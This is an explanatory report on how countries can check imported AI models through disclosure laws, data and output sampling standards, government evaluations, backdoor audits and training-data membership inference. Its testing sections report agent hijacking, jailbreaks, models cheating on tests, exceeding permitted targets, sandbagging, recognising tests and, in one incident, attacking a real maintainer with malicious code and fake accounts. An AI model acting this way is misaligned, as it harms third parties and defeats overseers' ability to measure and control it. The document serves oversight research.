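Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours and penalties tied to the cost of the computing power. SB 53 does not require these audits, allows 15 days for a report and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It also dropped a duty to disclose testing.

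New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as "trust but verify". The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires large frontier developers to have an independent firm audit their compliance every year.

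State officials could easily see whether a foreign developer had published the framework these laws require. If it had, they could compare its promises with whatever journalists, users or former employees revealed. They could not tell from the model whether the company had carried out the risk assessment it described. The Illinois audit would help most here because an outsider would have seen the company's records, but the company would have to let the auditor in.

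The future of the state laws is uncertain. President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were increasingly doing so. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This blocking power would resemble the FDA's power to refuse a shipment, at least for models offered as a service.

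### The federal order on neutral models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. The order applies only to models that the government buys.

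This rule covers behaviour, so an agency can test a model by asking it about elections, history or race, wherever the developer is. If the developer will not discuss the results, the agency can buy another model without first winning a court case, which makes procurement a convenient tool against a foreign company.

But one part of the order concerns the developer's intentions. It forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A slanted answer could come from a deliberate instruction or from the mix of internet text the model was trained on, and the answer alone may not show which. To find out, the agency would need documents such as the developer's instructions to the model. People also disagree about what a neutral answer is, so two honest testers could reach different verdicts on the same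 model.

### China's paired tests of data and answers

China has gone furthest in setting numerical standards for both training data and finished models. The Global Network Initiative reports that China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values" and models to be licensed before deployment. The security standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out how to assess a generative AI service. The "T" marks it as recommended, but a company that needs official approval has good reason to follow it.

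The standard developed from a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, and kept most of its numbers. Before collecting data from a source, a developer examines a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. Later, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, with the same 98 per cent minimum.

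For the finished model, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those tested. A third has at least 500 ordinary questions on sensitive topics, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them, which prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything.

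The arithmetic of food sampling also applies to the data check. A sample of 4,000 can contain up to 80 bad items and still pass. If 2.5 per cent of the training set were bad, the sample would contain about 100 bad items on average, and the set would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. The check is therefore quite good at measuring the general quality of a very large collection, but it is no use against rare sabotage. If one item in 100,000 carried a hidden instruction, the sample would miss all of them about 96 per cent of the time, and a single bad item would not fail the set anyway.

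A Chinese official with access to a foreign model could ask it the test questions without the developer's help, although the answers would not establish how the model would behave in every situation. Nobody could repeat the data check without the data. TC260-003 addressed this problem by limiting companies that build a service on someone else's model to models already registered with the authorities, so an uncooperative foreign developer's model could not lawfully be used in services offered to the public.

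### What the published training summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 for summaries under the European template. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and older models had until 2027, but many large developers had released new or updated models after the duty began.

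The search found four labelled summaries, all from smaller or more open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers scored each document on up to 242 criteria, such as whether a field was complete, clear and easy to find. They then calculated separate scores for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
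|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus** | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| **Bielik v3** | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| **Bria 3.2** | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| **SmolLM3** | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| **Phi-4** | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The high scores suggest that the template is workable, even for groups with much smaller legal teams than Google's. Phi-4's document left out whole sections. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to satisfy the Act.

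The scores measure the documents themselves, so a well-written false summary could score well. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, so no summary received two independent scores. The five documents also come from developers who chose to publish early, so they are weak evidence of what the largest companies will produce under threat of fines.

Readers of two of the summaries can learn what the latest developer added to the model, but not what the model had already learned. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and the search found no summary from Mistral. SmolLM3 also builds on an earlier model, but its summary leaves out the details of that model.

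### Why a training summary may change little

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions behind data transparency laws. The first is that the information the laws require serves their stated purpose. A statement that the training data includes personal information is almost useless to a person who wants to know whether a developer trained on her medical records. She needs to be able to ask about those records, and no current law requires developers to answer.

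The same problem affects rules meant to reduce bias. Developers can keep an unbalanced dataset from producing a biased model by giving more weight to under-represented examples during training, and a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. Testing the finished model for bias is therefore closer to what the public cares about.

The second assumption is that someone will enforce the duty and check the answers. Shen and colleagues use food labels as a warning. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. American regulators nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Statements about training data are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a food but a model does not contain a list of its training data.

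Financial incentives make the problem worse. AB 2013 would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. A developer that had secretly used pirated books could find it far cheaper to publish a vague summary than to give authors evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcing AB 2013, though Popular AI reports that California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce it. The European fines are large enough to change developers' incentives, but only if officials can discover that a summary is false.

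The third assumption is that disclosure will change how developers behave. Customers can punish bad practice only if they have an alternative, but most leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Developers can also disclose too much. After an American law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it because listing it was less risky for companies than omitting it. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of possible sources, making the important ones hard to find.

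Shen and colleagues still want disclosure, but with a standard format, a responsible agency and information that journalists, researchers or litigants can use. They also oppose duties that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to check them. For the pay and treatment of data workers, which leave no trace in a model, they suggest regulators rely on complaints. The EU's new whistleblower and complaint tools could help, because an employee abroad may be willing to talk even if the company is not.

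### What other importing countries have done

Most countries have less power over developers than the EU, California or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

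Several jurisdictions had set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of them could act on what they found. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses a system.

Leicht otherwise favours rules on inputs, but he thinks this is roughly where such countries should concentrate. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, these countries have little hope of controlling foreign developers and can do more about how models are deployed at home.

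It is unclear how much countries outside the EU gain from European law. One view in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare full documentation only for Europe, because the extra documentation costs little compared with the model. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be too expensive. Both views could be right about different duties. A safeguard trained into the weights protects users in Kenya as well as in France, at least until someone removes it. A confidential risk report sent to Brussels does not help a regulator in Nairobi, but anyone can read the public training summary once the developer has posted it.

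## What tests of a finished model can establish

A country can test an imported model even if it cannot get the developer's records, and several governments now test foreign models soon after release. How much a test proves depends on its design and on whether the testers had the model's weights.

### How testers build an evaluation

An evaluation needs a claim to test, a set of tasks, a way to get the model's best performance, a scoring rule and access to the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example because it explains most of the choices its testers made.

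A claim about a model has to be specific enough for a test result to contradict it. "GLM-5.2 is dangerous" is too vague, but testers can check whether GLM-5.2 can turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. Besides abilities like this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examines whether models will misbehave when they get the chance. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for such misbehaviour as still nascent.

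For the browser claim, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a flawed version of the software that runs web programs in Chrome and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for weaker attacks, on a scale from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

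Getting the model to do its best is called elicitation. A badly configured model looks weaker than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's own published scores. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, and for mathematics tests it added a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also gave the model software tools and allowed up to 300 messages for each browser task.

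Scoring is simple when a program can check whether an attack works. CAISI used other AI models to grade open-ended answers, and these graders can make mistakes. A correct answer also may not show that the model has the ability the task was meant to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some answers by breaking the rules in tests run by the security company Irregular. Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. On some tests of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI counts them as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what a model could do.

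### Testing with the weights, and testing through a service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on servers it controlled. It warned that the same tests on Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards. The American models in the comparison were available only as services, so CAISI tested their abilities on versions with the outer safety filters switched off. A foreign regulator would need the developer's help to test such versions.

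| Claim | With the weights | With a service connection only |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has a certain ability** | Testers can train it further to bring the ability out | A success is good evidence, but filters and refusals can hide the ability |
| **The model refuses harmful requests** | Testers can measure this, but anyone can remove the refusals later | Testers can measure this for the service as it is that day |
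| **The model withstands tailored attacks** | Testers can try as many attacks as they can afford | The operator can limit requests or block the account |
| **The model has no hidden behaviour** | Testers can also examine the internal activations | Testers see only the answers |
| **Customers of the service are safe** | Testers need the operator's filters and settings too | Testers can check this directly |

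Testing a model only through its developer's service can make the results less precise, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and the US government's CAISI published their results a week later, before the planned release of the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

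Downloaded weights have a different weakness, because people can change them after the test. An inspector can compute a hash of the file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters even one number in it. The hash ties the test results to that exact file, so a buyer can check whether a seller is offering the same one. But a company that fine-tunes or compresses the model produces a new file, and the old results may no longer apply.

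Refusals are especially easy to remove. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee estimated in a November 2026 report that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A rule that a downloadable model must refuse certain requests therefore protects ordinary users more than it hinders criminals.

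### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose hospitals want to use an imported model to summarise patients' records, and a regulator is worried that the model will leave out drug allergies. Testers run 3,000 different records through the model and find no missing allergies. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent (3 divided by 3,000), using the formula for food samples.

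If hospitals use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but this test cannot rule out 1,000. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day. If they had found one failure among the 3,000 trials, the upper limit would have risen to about 0.16 per cent, or nearly 1,600 failures a day.

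The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Small departures from these assumptions can matter more than the number of trials.

| Conditions of the test, with no failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different records, and testers notice every failure | 0.1% | 1,000 |
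| The same, but testers notice only 80% of failures | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| 100 records tried 30 times each, with the same result every time | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 different records, but 1% of real use is of a kind not tested | 1.1% | 11,000 |

In the third row, if the model always handles a given record in the same way, repeating the record adds no information, so the test amounts to only 100 trials. In the fourth row, the untested 1 per cent might be records in a language that the testers left out. The model could fail on all 10,000 of these records each day without contradicting the test results.

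So a regulator can reasonably accept 3,000 trials without a failure for a use in which a doctor checks every summary or a failure would do little harm. For a use in which one failure could kill someone, the regulator would need far more trials or another safeguard, such as a separate program that compares the summary with the list of allergies.

Random trials are a poor guide to deliberate misuse. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard, a person who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of success. Testers worried about misuse therefore have to imitate attackers and search for requests that work.

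### What official testers found in Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025. It compares them with American ones using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

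CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With that difference, on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1 in its favor. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a set of university-level science questions that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Training on public questions, deliberately or by accident, can raise a model's score, but this may explain only part of the difference because PortBench also demands longer and more practical work. CAISI chose its tests before it saw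 the results, so it could not pick them according to how badly DeepSeek scored. However, outsiders cannot check the private questions, and CAISI is part of the US government, while DeepSeek competes with US companies.

The US and UK governments reached similar results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. CAISI, the US evaluator, judged them to be close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones, and estimated the gap at four to seven months.

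The standard error of a test score understates the uncertainty, because it covers chance variation but not differences in how testers set up the model. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, while the joint British and American report two weeks later gave it 24 per cent. A law that banned models above a certain score would need to specify the set-up, because otherwise the same model could score below the limit in one laboratory and above it in another.

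In the joint report's tests, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attacks on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers had built in a route to the target. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Because it made only ten attempts, its true success rate on this network could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

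Other tests concern what attackers can make a model do to its own users. In agent hijacking, as CAISI describes it, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them and, for example, send out the user's private data. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. The testers also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, with jailbreaks the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

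GLM-5.2 did better, resisting all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. CAISI then used a program that generates new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other downloadable models but not as long as the American services. Its refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused to answer most of 30 openly malicious questions, but never refused when CAISI asked it to build browser attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose. A regulator who had seen only the results for the openly malicious questions would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

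Chinese models have quickly become more capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and never worked against the protected versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an importing country should repeat this comparison before relying on it. It can run the GLM-5.3 tests itself because the model's weights are public.

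Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks, as UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

### Why absence is harder to prove

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt, stopped too early or ran into a refusal.

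In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, in which the attacker can run any code. The most capable models achieved it in about 20. This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 was much weaker at the time. But if the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, zero successes would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 7 per cent, which might be enough for a criminal willing to keep trying.

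A finding that a model lacks a capability also goes out of date when people give a downloaded copy better tools, more time or further training. Regulators could treat a high score as enough to justify restrictions, treat a low score as provisional, and require new tests when better methods of eliciting capabilities appear.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these inferences assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is doubtful for recent models, which can often recognise tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. A model that has learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test could do very well in tests and still cause harm in use.

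In September 2026 OpenAI reported results from a test it had built after its models broke into Hugging Face. The test gave a model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went beyond the target it was allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and the new GPT-6 Astra in none. A few days later the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model. It warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

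According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs of it in the newer model.

In the hospital example, if the model recognised 41.1 per cent of the 3,000 trials as tests and its good behaviour in those trials is disregarded, 1,767 useful trials remain. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.17 per cent. This calculation is optimistic because researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness when the model writes about it. If the model could recognise every trial as a test without mentioning it, the 3,000 results might provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

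UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The model may have taken everything for a simulation. For a study published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the replays cannot show how much safer these models would be in real use.

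Telling a model it is in a simulation can also go wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which an outside partner had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

A model might also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK institute examined whether testers could catch sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that relied only on a model's answers failed to catch one that convincingly imitated a weaker model.

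But the second team could usually recover the hidden ability by training the model on a single correct example of the task. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability either way. But the regulator needs the model's weights, or an operator who will carry out the training.

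### Planted behaviours, and what the internals add

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can build a secret trigger into a model that changes its output. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of finding the trigger, even with extensive testing. The proof covers a broad class of models.

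The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve, which digital signatures also depend on. It covers models that sort inputs into categories, and a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography to hide the trigger. In that case, testing alone cannot guarantee that the model has no hidden trigger. Faults that arise by accident, or that an attacker plants more crudely, may be much easier to find. A tester with the weights might also notice the hidden mechanism, since the researchers proved only for some simple kinds of model that a trainer could conceal it from such a tester.

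Researchers have measured what deeper access adds by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. One such error was that the program was said to favour recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

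Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often name. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer of a foreign service would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison also does not show how well an inspector with only the weights would do.

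A later study found less benefit from examining models' internals. *AuditBench* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could find behaviours planted in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and did not disclose it when asked. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for generating a wide range of questions and studying the answers. How easily it found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted.

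Access to a model's internals can also help testers deal with evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers identified internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test, and suppressed it. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had made the model look somewhat better than it was. The method depends on identifying the right activity, and researchers cannot be sure that they have found all of it.

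In the audit studies, the organisers knew the answer and could count how often investigators got it right. Nobody knows the answer for a real imported model, so a regulator has to rely on the success rate from the experiments. Suppose an audit method finds three out of four planted objectives and never raises a false alarm, and a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular model has a planted objective. After a clean audit, that chance falls to about 2.7 per cent. It would fall less if real saboteurs hide their work better than the researchers did, and the regulator has no direct way to find out whether they do.

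## Finding out what data a model was trained on

Authors want to know whether a developer copied their books, and officials may want to check a developer's published summary of its training data. The four main methods for doing this all look for traces of the data in a model's weights or answers.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership inference**: score one disputed text | The model has probably trained on this text or a close copy | Usually the probability the model gives each token, which the weights reveal but many services hide |
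| **Dataset inference**: pool weak signals from many texts | The developer probably used the collection | The same, plus similar texts that the developer cannot have used |
| **Marker texts**: plant random strings before publication | The model trained on text that carried the marker | The same, plus the owner's list of unused strings |
| **Extraction**: get the model to repeat a long passage | The model has memorised the passage | A service can be enough, but the weights reveal more |

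### How membership inference works

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who can only query a model can tell if a particular record was in its training data (*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*). Most versions of this kind of test for language models now follow the same steps.

The tester first calculates a score for the disputed text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can feed it the text and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. A common score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Training on a text raises them, so a high score suggests that the model was trained on the text. But some texts are easy to predict, so a routine press release will usually score higher than a poem, whether or not the model was trained on either. Stronger tests therefore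 subtract the score that the same text gets from a reference model that did not train on it.

The tester then scores comparison texts that the developer cannot have used, and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. If the disputed text scores above the threshold, the tester concludes that the developer used it. If 10 of 1,000 comparison texts score above the threshold, the estimated false-positive rate is 1 per cent. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more texts that the developer did use.

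Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, most of the texts it flags may be flagged wrongly if few of the suspected texts were used. Suppose publishers suspect a developer of using 1,000 texts, and it actually used 100 of them. A test that detects 20 per cent of used texts, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, correctly flags 20 texts and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 69 per cent of the flags are correct. In general, if a share π of the suspected texts were used, and the test flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

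If the developer used only 10 of the 1,000 texts, the same test would flag 2 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so only 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. In the original example, if the true false-positive rate were 5 per cent instead of 1, the test would wrongly flag 45 texts and 31 per cent of its flags would be correct. A judge or regulator therefore needs to know the false-positive rate quite precisely.

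Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a text was in a model's training data that does not need them. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a text, collected many continuations and measured how much these overlapped with the real one. The method often did as well as tests that use probabilities, but it worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

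### Why the false-positive rate is hard to know

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers usually measure the wrong false positive rate. To accuse a developer fairly, a tester needs to know how the model would have scored the disputed text if the developer had left it out and changed nothing else. That would require retraining the model without the text, but outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model would cost far too much.

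Testers can use comparison texts in place of this missing model, but each way of choosing them has a flaw. Texts published after training ended mention newer events, so a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date. But the developer may have last collected texts from that source years earlier, in which case neither set could have been used in training.

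An author could instead compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because encyclopaedias, reviews and fan sites often use the name. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from their writing.

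### A controlled experiment with OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built the missing comparison for one model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models and the order in which they processed it. The institute trained the smallest model, which has one billion weights, on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a second stage. The researchers started from the institute's checkpoint between the two stages and repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens with documents of their own. They could then compare their model with the institute's original, which had not been trained on those documents.

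The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. They flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to train on. The main results come from the documents in 4,832 of these pairs. The researchers had searched the earlier training data to make sure that these documents were new to the model, and they inserted each chosen document once.

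On average, the training left a clear trace. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs, and the average difference corresponds to about 2 per cent more probability for each token. But the gains varied so much between documents that they rarely showed whether a particular one had been used. With the twin as the reference model and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test identified 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. If a developer had used a tenth of the suspected documents, only about 30 per cent of those the test flagged would be correctly identified. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6 per cent, hardly better than the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

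The test did better when the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document.

| Type of document, inserted once | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 8.5% |
| Whole scientific papers | 5.5% |
| Opening parts of scientific papers | 2.8% |

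Short posts were easier to identify than long papers. The average gain per token was similar for all document types, but other factors made the papers' scores vary more. Part of this variation may come from the experiment itself, because scientific papers made up 90 per cent of the inserted text and shifted the model's predictions for such papers in general. A refined score that accounted for the noise in each document's result raised the rate to 12.5 per cent for whole papers and to 28.5 and 50.8 per cent for the two groups of Wikipedia pages.

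Scoring more of a long paper's text helped only up to a point. Papers inserted into the training data scored higher than papers left out 59 per cent of the time when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens, and 73 per cent of the time with 4,096 tokens, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Repetition helped much more. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test caught 14 per cent of papers that appeared twice in the training data, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. The repetition figures are rough, because each group had only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that the owner of a much-copied text has a far better chance of proving its use than the owner of an obscure one.

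A developer cannot rely on post-training to remove the evidence. After both models went through the institute's full post-training, 89 per cent of the average difference remained.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) also found that many verdicts on single texts were no better than a coin flip, even when the test beat guessing on average, because chance differences between training runs changed the result.

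### From one document to a collection

A publisher or newspaper usually cares about thousands of texts. Dataset inference averages over many texts, which cancels much of the random variation. The tester scores every text in the disputed collection and in a comparison collection, then checks whether the disputed texts score higher on average by more than chance would explain.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging n pairs raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.71√n. This ratio must reach about 2.49 to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the collection with a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation. That requires about (2.49 / 0.71)², or 12.3, pairs, which rounds up to 13. Banaei and colleagues confirmed the number by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their results.

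Those 13 pairs are enough only with the twin, the exact counterfactual model that a real investigator would almost never have. A model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order required 14 pairs. With the public checkpoint from before the second stage, a more realistic reference, the number rose to 87. An importing country might be able to retrain a reference model if the developer had published its data and methods, as the K2 Team did. The results come from a very small model and a single stage of training, so they do not establish how many pairs other audits would need.

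The choice of comparison texts matters even more than the number of pairs. Training on some scientific papers also made papers that the researchers had left out more probable, and this increase was almost twice the extra increase from inserting a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers that they had never inserted with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 per cent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. A larger collection would not have helped, because the difference was systematic and averaging removes only random differences.

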